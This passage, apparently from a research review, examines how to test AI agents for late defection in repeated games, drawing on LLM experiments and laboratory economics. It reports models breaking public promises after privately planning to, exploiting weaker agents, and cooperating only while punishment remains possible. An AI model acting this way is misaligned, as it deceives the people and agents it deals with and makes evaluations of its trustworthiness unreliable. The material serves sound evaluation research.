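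| The prompt announces 15 rounds | Plays round ten as before | Defects in round 15 instead |

The first change needs no new experiment if the evaluator has kept the full record, because the evaluator can select the runs in which the partner cooperated in all of the first nine rounds. The third change is the most direct test of whether the announcement matters. Existing studies allow a rough version of this comparison. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* kept the end hidden, and cooperation did not collapse in the last round. But the models and partners differed between studies, so a proper test would vary only the announcement.

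Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested something close to the second change in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*. Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro acted as rival firms, each choosing how much to produce. More output lowers the price for both. If each firm produces 5 units, neither can gain by changing its output alone, and each earns 25. If both produce only 3.75 units, each earns about 28.

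The agents learned to limit their output within five rounds. In one test, the experimenters made the rival produce 5.625 units in round six. The other agent retaliated by producing 5, then returned to 3.75 once the rival had cut its output. The end of the run had a separate effect. An agent raised its output to 4.5 in round nine without provocation, and the final choice was 5.25, the most profitable reply to 4.5. The agents' written reasoning included calculations of how many rounds were left. Yao and colleagues describe individual runs but don't say how many there were, so their work shows that both effects can occur in one model but not how often.

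*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a more intrusive method, which estimates, after each sentence of a model's reasoning, the probability the model gives to facing an opponent that always cooperates and the probability that the model will defect. The games lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt did not include this number. If an evaluator told the model which round was last, the same method could show whether the probability of defection rises after a sentence about the opponent's most recent move or after one about the round number.

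### Whether the models planned to defect

Affonso interprets Gemini 3 Pro's play as the reputation building that Kreps and colleagues described. Part of the evidence is what the models wrote before each choice. The Gemini 3 models often used the words "trust" and "reputation" through round nine, then switched to "strategic" and "defect" in round ten. In a sample reply for round seven, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "building trust is key" and cooperated to maintain its reputation.

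The change in vocabulary adds little to what the moves already show, because a model explaining a defection will naturally use the word "defect". Over all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro used "trust" almost equally often, 3.9 and 3.8 times per 1,000 words, although they ended their runs in opposite ways. It would be more informative if a model wrote in round three that it intended to defect in round ten, but word counts cannot show that.

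The timing fits a simpler rule than the 1982 equilibrium. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated equally often in rounds eight and nine, with no sign that cooperation declined before the last round. An agent would play this way if it expected its partner to reciprocate and planned to defect once its partner could no longer retaliate. That plan is the best reply to tit-for-tat, and it does not require the model to form beliefs about how its partner is reasoning. The model also cannot learn from earlier runs to defect a round sooner, as people did in the laboratory.

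The choice of opponents also makes defection weaker evidence of a model's intentions. Defecting earns more than cooperating in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma against all 13 programs, and in all ten rounds against those that always cooperate, always defect or choose at random. No person or live agent lost anything when Gemini defected. The prompt mentioned only "another player", and the results do not show what the models took that player to be. Gemini 3 Pro fits the definition of a late exploiter in these games, but they do not establish whether it would treat a customer the same way.

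In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided each round into stages to find out whether betrayals were planned. Each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. The researchers counted a betrayal as premeditated if the agent broke its announcement and had already written in its private plan that it would. They tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games, with five agents per group, ten rounds per run and 20 runs per condition.

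In one game, the diner's dilemma, the group splits a restaurant bill equally. Each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish, but all are worse off if everyone does. GPT-5.2 broke its announcement 96.7% of the time in this game, and it had already privately planned more than 96% of those breaches. In a game where one player must volunteer to take a loss for everybody's benefit, it had planned only 4.5% of its breaches and mostly changed its choice after hearing the others' announcements.

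Agents can break an announcement without betraying the other players. In the diner's dilemma, groups of Llama agents broke theirs 98.4% of the time by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. As a result, they earned almost as much as they would have with full cooperation. The evaluator therefore has to record who gained from each broken announcement.

Shi and colleagues also caution that a private plan is generated text and may not reflect how the model reaches its decision. Since the agents wrote a new plan every round, "premeditated" means planned a moment earlier, not prepared over nine rounds.

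Evaluators could adapt the method to late exploiters by telling agents that the game ends after round ten and asking each one in round one for a private plan covering all ten rounds. The plans could help distinguish an agent that intends from the start to defect in round ten, while promising its partner lasting cooperation, from one that notices the opportunity only when it arrives. Asking for a plan may itself give agents the idea of a final betrayal, so evaluators would also need runs without the question.

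### Whether cooperation in the last round is commitment

Affonso suggests that the most cooperative Claude models value cooperation for its own sake. The best evidence comes from their games against the program that always cooperates. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's frontier models cooperated with it in every round, including the last, as a committed cooperator would. Retaliation plays no part in this result because the program never defects. However, each model played only one match against the program in that game.

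Affonso acknowledges another explanation, that these models may not be inclined to reason back from the end. Weaker models give a clear example. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, in a ten-round public goods game where each of four players had 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. People's contributions in the same game fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, whereas the models' mostly stayed level or rose.

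Even when the prompt explicitly identified the last round, the largest model still gave its usual amount in that round in all but one of the settings tested. It did give more when told that the others gave more, and it gave between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. It seems to have responded to the kind of game the prompt described without considering which round it was in. An evaluator who saw only the last round might wrongly conclude that the model was committed to cooperating.

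Claude Opus 4.6 was probably capable of finding the selfish option, because it readily chose that option in the experiments by Shi and colleagues. In groups that mixed it with GPT-5.2, both models said in the first round that they would order the cheap dish, then ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. In Affonso's test, by contrast, Opus cooperated in the first round of all 72 runs. No partner had acted yet in either case, so retaliation cannot explain the difference.

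Opus also exploited a weaker partner. When one Llama agent sat with four Opus agents, the Opus agents announced that they would order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish after their announcements. It earned an average of 0.02 a round, while each Opus agent averaged 2.62, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds.

The instructions probably explain part of this contrast. Shi and colleagues told each agent to "make a strategic decision to maximize your outcome". Their games also had more players and a stage for announcements, so the wording may not be the only cause. But results from a second benchmark support the same explanation.

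*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where self-interest conflicts with the common good, and told them to maximise their own points. When each game lasted a single round, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B defected almost every time. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. A known last round gives an agent the same incentives as a single-round game, yet Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 28 of its 87 last rounds in Affonso's test.

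A model's prompt can thus determine whether it is a committed cooperator or an exploiter. Users will often tell their agents to get the best deal, so evaluators should run the test with the instructions that agents will receive in deployment.

Results can also change from one version of a model to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell by almost half between rounds nine and ten, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, cooperated in 58.9% of runs in both rounds. Over several generations, the average cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Developers have since released newer models than any in these studies. The tests show which patterns language models can produce, but they are a poor guide to what a current model will do in its last round.

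### The round of first defection

A common way to summarise late defection is to record the round in which each agent first defects. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) used this measure to test whether models, like people, first defect earlier as they gain experience. Five agents running on the same model formed a group, and every pair played ten rounds. The groups then repeated this, with each agent seeing anonymous records of earlier play. In the prompt, the researchers told agents that the game would last "exactly" the stated number of rounds and instructed them to maximise their total score.

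The five open models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They often did not follow the human pattern of cooperating steadily and then defecting for good. Some switched back and forth between the two, and others defected early for no apparent reason.

This irregular play makes the round of first defection a misleading measure. An agent that defects once by accident in round two and cooperates in the other nine rounds scores 2, while an agent that deliberately defects only in round ten scores 10 and looks more trustworthy. Interpreting the score requires knowing what the agent did afterwards and how often it defects by accident.

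Jung and colleagues also tested whether steady cooperators sustain cooperation in others, as Mao and colleagues had found with people. They instructed two of the five agents to be forgiving and not to defect merely because the game was ending. The effect on the other three depended on the type of model. Models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated about 9 percentage points more often and first defected 0.6 rounds later. Ordinary chat models cooperated 10 points less often and first defected 1.4 rounds earlier. Google's Gemma first defected almost three rounds earlier. Some models may have reciprocated the steady cooperation while others exploited it.

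The written reasoning of one model, Qwen3-8B, helps to explain the early defections. The model often let p be the chance that its partner would cooperate, then calculated that cooperating would earn 3p on average and defecting would earn 4p + 1. Defecting always comes out ahead in this calculation because the calculation ignores how the current move affects the partner's later moves.

The experimenters then added one sentence to the prompt, reminding the model that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total score. With this reminder, the model cooperated more and first defected later. But the reminder gives an agent a reason to cooperate only while rounds remain, so a developer who uses it to reduce early defection may end up with an agent that exploits others late in the game.

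### Safeguards that still work in the last round

Repetition cannot restrain a selfish agent in a round that it knows to be the last. Tewolde and colleagues compared it with other ways of making cooperation pay:

- **Repetition:** the same agents meet again, with a continuation probability of 0.8.
- **Reputation:** each agent meets a new partner every round and sees part of that partner's record.
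- **Mediation:** agents may let a mediator choose for them, under rules that everyone knows in advance.
- **Contracts:** agents agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, the agents proposed the terms themselves and voted on them. Every combination of models played each version three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. The scores below are scaled so that universal defection scores 0 and universal cooperation scores 1. The last column comes from a simulation in which users keep switching to the models that earn more.

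| Safeguard | Average score | Score after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition worked fairly well here because the agents never knew which round was the last. Reputation worked much less well, and giving agents more information about their partners' history did not help. This is a warning for marketplaces that rely on ratings to keep AI agents honest, although these agents saw only the last three rounds of a partner's record.

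Mediation and contracts do not depend on later rounds to sustain cooperation. In the running example, suppose the two traders sign a contract that requires anyone who cheats an honest partner to give that partner 3 points. Cheating an honest partner then earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, less than the 3 for an honest deal. Being honest with a cheat earns 0 + 3 = 3 points, more than the 1 for cheating in return. Honesty is therefore the better choice in every round, including the tenth, whatever the partner does.

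A mediator can achieve a similar result by cooperating for both traders if both delegate to it, and defecting for a trader who delegates alone. Neither trader can then gain by refusing to delegate and then exploiting the other.

These are good reasons for a marketplace operator to use contracts when agents know that a relationship is ending. But contracts, like a random end, make late exploiters and committed cooperators behave alike.

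Contracts also allow a different kind of exploitation. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14 on average, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues remark that Claude was sometimes "overly nice". Evaluators who allow binding agreements should therefore examine the terms agents accept as well as their moves.

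## Choosing an end that agents cannot predict

Contracts can keep agents honest even when they know which round is last. An evaluator can instead stop them from predicting the last round by hiding when it will come or choosing it at random.

| | Announced end | Hidden end | Random end |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents know | The last round | Only what they can guess | The chance of another round |
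| What a late exploiter does | Defects in the end zone | Depends on its guess | Keeps cooperating with a partner that would punish it, if the chance is high enough |
| What the evaluator can calculate | The end zone, given a prior | Little, without knowing the agents' guesses | The lowest chance at which cooperation pays |

A hidden end is easy to set up, but the results are hard to interpret. Dal Bó (2004) objected in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* that experimenters cannot control how long players expect such a game to last, and that players do not know one another's expectations. Suppose two late exploiters take a test with a hidden end at round 15. One guesses ten rounds and defects in round ten, while the other guesses 50 and cooperates throughout. The second looks more trustworthy, but the two differ only in their guesses. With a random end, every agent starts with the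 same stated chance of the test ending after a given round.

### How likely another round must be

Suppose that B cooperates until A defects, then defects for ever, and that the continuation probability δ is the same after every round. If A always cooperates, it gets 3 now, 3 more with probability δ, another 3 with probability δ², and so on, for an expected total of 3 ÷ (1 − δ). If A defects now, it gets 5 and then 1 in every later round. Cooperation pays at least as well when

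3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. In terms of the four payoffs, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P) = (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5.

Defecting gains A 2 points once and loses it 2 points in every later round, so A must expect at least one later round on average for cooperating to score as well as defecting. The expected number of later rounds is δ ÷ (1 − δ), which is 1 when δ is 0.5, 3 when it is 0.75 and 9 when it is 0.9. A gains nothing by waiting to defect, because the chance of another round is the same in every round.

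An evaluator who wants late exploiters to keep cooperating should choose a continuation probability well above this minimum, for several reasons:

- B may be more forgiving. If B plays tit-for-tat, A can defect once, accept one round of retaliation and then return to mutual cooperation. That gains A 2 points now and costs it 3 in the next round, so δ must be at least 2/3.
- A may doubt that B will cooperate at all. If A thinks B is equally likely to be the punishing partner or one that always defects, starting with cooperation pays only if δ is at least 0.6.
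- A may be impatient. If it values each round only 90% as much as the one before, δ must be at least 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. If B defects in every round, A does best to defect too, however likely another round is.

### Why a known maximum matters

Suppose the evaluator draws the last round at random from rounds 7 to 15 and tells the agents so. After round 7, the chance of another round is 8/9. It falls to 1/2 after round 14 and to zero after round 15. Cooperation still unravels if both agents are self-interested, reason perfectly and know this about each other:

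1. If play reaches round 15, both agents know that it is the last round, so they defect.
2. In round 14, there may be one more round, but both agents will defect in it whatever they do now. Cooperating in round 14 therefore gains them nothing, and they defect.
3. The same reasoning applies to round 13 and to every earlier round.

The second step works no matter how likely round 15 is, so the random draw does not help. In theory, raising the maximum to 1,000 would not help either.

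The prediction changes if A has a less sophisticated partner. If the partner is certain to cooperate until betrayed, a late exploiter does best to cooperate through round 13. In round 14, it can expect 5.5 points whether it cooperates or defects, and in round 15 it defects. Only two runs in nine reach round 14, and one in nine reaches round 15, so most runs would end before the exploiter defected.

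The range from 7 to 15 comes from the first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, which described a game of random length with a known upper limit. Theory predicts defection in every round of that game, but not in the game the models actually played, which had 15 rounds and a hidden length. Evaluators should therefore check the exact prompts before comparing agents' behavior with theory, since one sentence about the length can change the prediction from constant defection to possible cooperation.

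### What can reveal the maximum

Agents may work out a maximum that nobody has announced. Possible clues include:

- **Round counters.** "Round 9 of 10" gives away the end. "Round 9" alone still lets an agent compare its position with the usual length of such tests.
- **Token budgets.** Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an agent sees that it has 60,000 tokens left and each round uses 4,000, it can calculate that at most 15 rounds remain.
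- **Context limits.** A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once. If the full record stays in the prompt and grows by 2,000 tokens a round, a limit of 100,000 tokens allows no more than 50 rounds.
- **Habits of test design.** Affonso, Jung and colleagues and Teo all used ten-round games. A model trained on papers like these has reason to be suspicious of round ten.
- **Earlier runs.** An agent that remembers previous runs will soon learn a hidden length if the evaluator never changes it.

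Evaluators can remove several of these clues by omitting the counter, hiding the budget and showing only recent rounds. They can also draw a new length for every run, but they must draw it from the distribution they describe to the agents. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses the payoffs of the running example and a prompt that gives a 70% chance of at least one more round and states that the opponent knows the same rules and probability. If that probability is true, only about one run in 72 should continue past round 12. An evaluator who stated 70% but always played 30 rounds would give agents good reason to disbelieve the prompt.

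An agent that suspects it is being tested may plan as if the game ends when the test does, whatever the prompt says about further rounds. Economists have raised a similar objection to random endings in laboratory experiments. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, cite an argument by Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich that participants know no experimenter can continue forever. Every experiment would then have a maximum length, and backward induction would apply. Dal Bó accepted that participants may have their own beliefs about when the experimenter will stop, but replied that a higher continuation probability will still make them expect more future rounds, as long as those beliefs do not change much in response.

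A distant maximum also has little effect on what agents can expect to earn. With a continuation probability of 0.75, only about one run in 4,200 reaches round 30, so a limit there barely changes the gain from defecting in round one. The limit matters only to agents that reason backward from round 30 to the first round and are sure their partners do the same.

### A small doubt about the length

Unravelling requires the length, or at least its maximum, to be common knowledge, meaning that both agents know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without limit. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games*, proved that an "exponentially small departure" from this assumption is enough to make cooperation possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If T is the number of rounds, the departure is small in three senses:

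- The players always know T to within a fixed number of rounds. In an early version of the paper, they know it to within one round.
- With probability 1 − ε, where ε is small, they know T exactly, and the chain of "each knows that the other knows" runs to about εT steps.
- The deviation of T from its expected value is exponentially small.

For example, if ε is 1% and T is 1,000, the players know the exact length 99% of the time, and the chain has about ten steps, far fewer than they would need to reason back from round 1,000 to round one. By Neyman's result, any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure on its own are close to those of some equilibrium, so steady cooperation is one possibility among many.

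Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2012), in *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end*, created this kind of doubt in the laboratory. Two players each received a number. One number was the true length of the run and the other was five less, but neither player knew which they had. If player A receives 20, A knows the run will end after round 20 or 25. If it ends after round 25, player B has received 25 and thinks the run may last 30 rounds. A therefore knows there will be no round 26 but cannot be sure that B knows this.

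Each further step of "A thinks that B thinks" adds five rounds to the possible maximum, so the players have no shared maximum from which to reason backward. Mutual cooperation until the second-last round and mutual defection are then both equilibrium outcomes, and many participants cooperated.

Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, studied players who each privately know a deadline by which the game must end. Cooperation can survive even when their deadlines are strongly correlated. AI agents with separate token budgets may be in a similar position, since each knows when it must stop but not when its partner must. A private budget should therefore undermine cooperation less than a maximum length stated in both agents' prompts.

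Small doubts about the game's length also cause trouble when the evaluator wants an announced end. If the evaluator tells agents that the game lasts "about ten rounds", a late exploiter may cooperate in round ten in case there is an eleventh, so cooperating in that round no longer shows commitment. The evaluator should give the exact number of rounds in the prompt and tell the agents that they have all received the same information.

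### How people respond to a random end

Neyman proved that cooperation is possible, but experiments are needed to show how often it occurs. Dal Bó compared random and fixed lengths with the same expected number of rounds, in an experiment with 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die in public after each round to decide whether play continued, and the probability of continuing was zero, one-half or three-quarters. The other sessions had announced lengths of one, two or four rounds. Participants played up to ten runs under each rule, always with a new partner, and the table leaves out the first three runs.

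| Rule | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, announced | 10% | | | |
| No chance of a second round | 9% | | | |
| Two rounds, announced | 13% | 7% | | |
| 50% chance of another round | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Four rounds, announced | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| 75% chance of another round | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

When the expected length was the same, people cooperated more in games with a random end than in games with an announced end, starting in the first round. The gap was largest in round four, when people with an announced end cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games. In a separate experiment, 93% of participants estimated the length of random-end games correctly or too low, so the difference was not simply due to people expecting those games to last longer.

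Dal Bó also tested the continuation-probability condition with two sets of payoffs. The minimum probability was 35/65 (about 0.54) for the first set and 25/55 (about 0.45) for the second, so with a 50% chance of another round, mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium only for the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. Mutual cooperation was more common when it could be an equilibrium, as the condition predicts, but it still didn't occur in most rounds.

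The gap in cooperation between the two ending rules widened with practice. In four-round runs, cooperation fell from 32% in the first run to 21% in the tenth. When there was a 75% chance of another round, it rose from 40% to 46%, with large swings in between.

Normann and Wallace found much weaker effects. Eighty students played in pairs, and every pair played at least 22 rounds. One group knew that round 22 was the last. A second knew only that there would be at least 22 rounds. From round 22 on, the chance of another round was one-sixth in the third group and five-sixths in the fourth. With these payoffs, cooperation could be an equilibrium only if that chance was at least about 0.31, which was true only in the fourth group.

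| Ending | Cooperation in the first 22 rounds |
|---|---|
| Announced after round 22 | 42% |
| Hidden | 51% |
| Random, with a one-sixth chance of another round | 60% |
| Random, with a five-sixths chance of another round | 61% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The two random ends produced almost the same level of cooperation, although the theory predicts cooperation under only one of them. Cooperation dropped significantly in rounds 20 to 22 only when people knew that round 22 was the last.

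With ten pairs in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. In the group with the announced end, the number of cooperative choices per pair ranged from 1 to all 44. The published version, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma experiment* (2012), suggests another reason, which is that people may need to play several runs before they respond to backward induction, and each pair played only one. This is consistent with Dal Bó's finding that the effect of the rule grows with practice.

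A random end can make cooperation harder to sustain than a fixed length does. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues found this when people could change their choices almost continuously instead of in separate rounds. With a fixed length, people also postponed their defections near the end as they gained experience. Evaluators should be cautious about applying results from round-by-round games to agents that can respond to each other within moments.

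The condition also predicts individual behaviour poorly. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2024) had people play against a computer that they knew would punish any defection for ever. Participants had no doubt about how their partner would play, yet only 1% to 2% of them behaved exactly as the theory predicts in every run.

Even with a random end, cooperation tends to fall during a run, and an evaluator could mistake this for late exploitation. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, give a simple explanation in which no player reacts to the approaching end. Suppose that half of the players always defect and the other half cooperate until their partner defects. If they are paired at random, 50% cooperate in round one but only 25% do in round two, because half of the cooperators have met a defector.

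### Guaranteeing some rounds before the random end

Few runs last long under a random end, so an evaluator may want to guarantee a minimum number of rounds, for example by promising ten rounds and using a random end after that. However, the penalty for defecting then shrinks as the guaranteed rounds run out. Suppose A's partner punishes a defection in every later round. If A defects in round one, it loses 2 points in each of the nine remaining guaranteed rounds, plus any that follow. If A defects in round ten, it loses points only in later rounds, which may not happen.

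If the continuation probability after the block is below 0.5, A does better to defect in round ten, and fully rational agents would then defect in every earlier round too. Theory predicts this for Normann and Wallace's group with a one-sixth chance of another round. If the probability is higher, cooperation can last, but agents still have more to lose by defecting early in the block than late. Fréchette and Yuksel cite an experiment on competing firms in which the firms colluded more in the guaranteed rounds than after random termination began.

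They tested two ways to guarantee four rounds while keeping the incentives of a 75% continuation probability:

- **A block with shrinking payoffs.** Every payoff falls by a quarter from one guaranteed round to the next. In the running example, mutual cooperation would be worth 3, 2.25, 1.69 and 1.27 points. From round five, payoffs stop shrinking, and each further round has a 75% chance of taking place. A future round is therefore worth as much relative to the present one as under an ordinary random end.
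- **A block with delayed news.** Players complete four rounds before they learn whether the run has already ended and, if so, in which round. Only rounds up to that point count towards their earnings. If the run has not ended, they play another block of four.

Fréchette and Yuksel compared these designs with an ordinary random end. With their first payoffs, steady mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium if the continuation probability was at least 0.29. They then changed the payoffs so that this minimum rose to 0.86, which was too high for such cooperation to be an equilibrium in their games.

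| Design | Cooperation in round 1, minimum 0.29 | Cooperation in round 1, minimum 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random end | 75% | 20% |
| Shrinking payoffs | 53% | 25% |
| Delayed news | 61% | 18% |

People responded to the change under all three designs, most strongly under the ordinary random end. Shrinking payoffs produced the steadiest cooperation within a run. With delayed news, cooperation rose slightly at the start of each new block, but this had stopped by the twelfth run.

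Delayed news seems the better choice for most evaluations of AI agents, because every run yields at least four rounds and the stakes stay the same throughout. However, the prompt has to explain that some choices may not count, and nobody has shown that language models treat such choices as people do. An evaluator should first check that an agent plays the opening round much the same way under this rule as under an ordinary random end.

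Random differences in run length can also distort a comparison between agents. Under the ordinary random end, people were more likely to start a run by cooperating if their previous run had been long. Fréchette and Yuksel drew the run lengths in the sessions with an ordinary random end and reused the same sequences under the other designs. An evaluator comparing several models can also use the same sequence of lengths for each, so that no model gets longer runs by luck.

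### How AI agents respond to a stated chance of another round

A random end restrains a late exploiter only if the agent takes the stated probability of ending into account. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied that probability in tournaments with the payoffs of the running example. The prompt gave a 10%, 25% or 75% chance that the match would end after each round. The continuation probabilities were therefore 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, and only the last is below the minimum of 0.5. Matches also had a cap of 30 rounds, but the prompt did not include it.

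Most tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic programs, such as tit-for-tat, and of two language models. After each of five phases, the more successful players became more numerous. The models played differently depending on how likely a match was to end, and they often mentioned the horizon in their nearly 32,000 written explanations of their moves. Google's Gemini models adapted to the conditions and exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even when they did much worse as a result.

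An agent can mention the horizon and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In one match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, a Gemini model defected on its fourth move, explaining that "I should prioritize maximizing my points in the short term". But it could expect three more rounds, enough for cooperation to earn more points than defection against a partner that punishes defection. It also noted that its opponent had defected twice in three rounds. The opponent was a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which defects only in response to a defection, so Gemini must have defected first.

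Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each combination of model generation and probability only once, and their newest model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tournaments show that a stated probability can influence a model's play, but they don't reliably measure how much.

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) made a closer comparison with people by repeating Dal Bó's experiment with six models. They used one of his two sets of payoffs and the same random and fixed game lengths, and told each model that it was an undergraduate recruited for a research project.

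| Expected rounds | People, fixed length | People, random end | Models, fixed length | Models, random end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| 2 | 10% | 27% | 21% | 38% |
| 4 | 21% | 38% | 24% | 38% |

The two rules in the first row describe the same game, since a single round is the same as a zero chance of a second. People treated them alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a chance of continuing, even though that chance was zero. Raising the chance of another round from 50% to 75% made people more cooperative but had almost no effect on the models' average cooperation. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the models respond to the presence of future rounds but not to how likely they are.

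The average hides large differences between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 37.5% of the announced single rounds and in all of the rounds with a zero chance of continuing, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 25% and 62.5%. Without these two Anthropic models, which accounted for almost all of the misreading, the averages were about 9% under both rules. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 defected nearly every time under every rule. Even a 75% chance of another round did not make them cooperate as a marketplace operator would hope.

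The largest Qwen 2.5 model that Teo tested likewise responded to whether the prompt stated a fixed length or a probability of continuing, but not to the approach of the last round. Smaller models gave about the same amount under either prompt. Teo thinks the models retrieve a typical response to a category of game instead of working out what to do from the current round. The frontier models in Affonso's study that stopped cooperating only in round ten must have used the round number, and Teo suggests that this ability may appear in models larger than the Qwen models tested.

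The effect of long-horizon wording varies by model and game. In one of Jung and colleagues' experiments, it kept a reasoning model's cooperation with a generous partner higher and steadier, but hardly changed how an ordinary instruction-tuned model played. *Coopshift* (2026) gave models from seven lineages identical records of earlier play and asked for one more decision. One prompt said this was the final round. The other gave a 99% chance of another round, said future rounds would reveal the model's actions, and told the model to maximize its long-run points.

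The second prompt increased cooperation in a game about sharing a common resource and made little difference on average in a public goods game. In the traveler's dilemma, where two players each claim a sum of money and the lower claim earns a bonus, it led the models to make lower, less cooperative claims. The prompts differed in three respects, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the probability.

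Evaluators should check that an agent responds to the continuation probability before they rely on a random end to restrain it. They can play the agent against a program that defects forever once the agent defects, and tell the agent that the chance of another round is 25% in some runs and 90% in others. They can then compare its choices in round one. A self-interested agent that understands the game and knows how the program plays should defect at 25% and cooperate at 90%. If the agent cooperates equally often at both, the random end is not why it cooperates.

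## What surprise gains in conduct and loses in information

A random end gives a late exploiter a reason to cooperate in every round, so an evaluator cannot tell the exploiter from an agent that would cooperate anyway. In the earlier example of 20 committed cooperators, 50 late exploiters and 30 agents that always defect, each agent plays a partner that cooperates until betrayed. The game either lasts exactly ten rounds or has a 90% chance of continuing after each round.

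| | Announced end | Random end |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the agents cooperate | 65% | 70% |
| Agents with a clean record | 20 | 70 |
| Chance that an agent with a clean record is committed | 100% | 29% |

Real agents would not divide so neatly, but the same conflict remains, because good behavior reveals less about an agent when it has a stronger incentive to behave well.

Regulators face a similar choice in deciding whether to announce inspections. Economists have worked out when announced or surprise inspections are better and, for nursing homes, estimated how much the choice affects conduct and information.

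### When a regulator should announce its inspections

In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) modelled a regulator and a firm whose quality is either high or low. The firm earns more when the public thinks its quality is high. Effort makes high quality more likely, but outsiders can't see the effort. Quality persists for a time, so a firm that stops trying does not get worse at once. Each inspection costs the regulator money and shows everyone the firm's current quality. The regulator commits to an inspection policy in advance and wants the firm to always make a full effort.

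Effort today benefits the firm only if the resulting quality lasts until the next inspection. Let r be the rate at which the firm discounts future income, λ the rate at which its quality is liable to change, and k the cost of effort. If the next inspection comes at time T, the firm makes a full effort at time t when

average of e^(−(r + λ)(T − t)) ≥ k(r + λ) ÷ λ.

The average covers all the dates on which the firm thinks the inspection might come. The left side is close to 1 when the inspection is imminent and falls towards 0 as the inspection gets further away.

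Suppose r is 0.1 a year, λ is 1 a year and k is 0.2, so the right side is 0.22. A regulator with announced dates then has to inspect every 16.5 months, because with longer gaps a firm that had just been inspected would stop trying. Shortly before each date, the firm has far more incentive than it needs. A regulator that inspects at random can avoid this excess by inspecting at a constant rate of 0.31 a year, or once every 3.2 years on average, which keeps the left side at exactly 0.22 all the time. Random inspections therefore produce the same effort with fewer than half as many inspections, which is why Varas and colleagues find a constant random rate best when the regulator cares only about incentives.

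Random timing is less efficient for gathering information. Suppose a firm that makes a full effort has high quality half of the time. If an inspection finds high quality, the chance that the firm has high quality is 95% five weeks later, 68% after one year and 52% after three. The regulator would therefore learn little from a second inspection after five weeks. When random inspections come once a year on average, about one gap in ten is five weeks or shorter, and about one in seven is longer than two years. A regulator that only wants information does best to wait until it is uncertain enough to justify the cost of another inspection. This takes a fixed time after each result, so the best policy is to inspect on a schedule. This argument assumes that the information has some use of its own, such as helping families to choose a school.

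If both information and incentives matter, the best policy may combine the two. The regulator leaves a firm alone for a fixed period after each inspection. When this pause ends, it inspects some of the firms and puts the rest in a pool, from which it picks firms at random at a constant rate. With the numbers above, each of these policies gives firms just enough reason to keep working:

| Pause after an inspection | Share of firms inspected as the pause ends | Average time between inspections |
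|---|---|---|
| None | No fixed date | 3.2 years |
| 6 months | 21% | 3.1 years |
| 12 months | 57% | 2.4 years |
| 16.5 months | 100% | 1.4 years |

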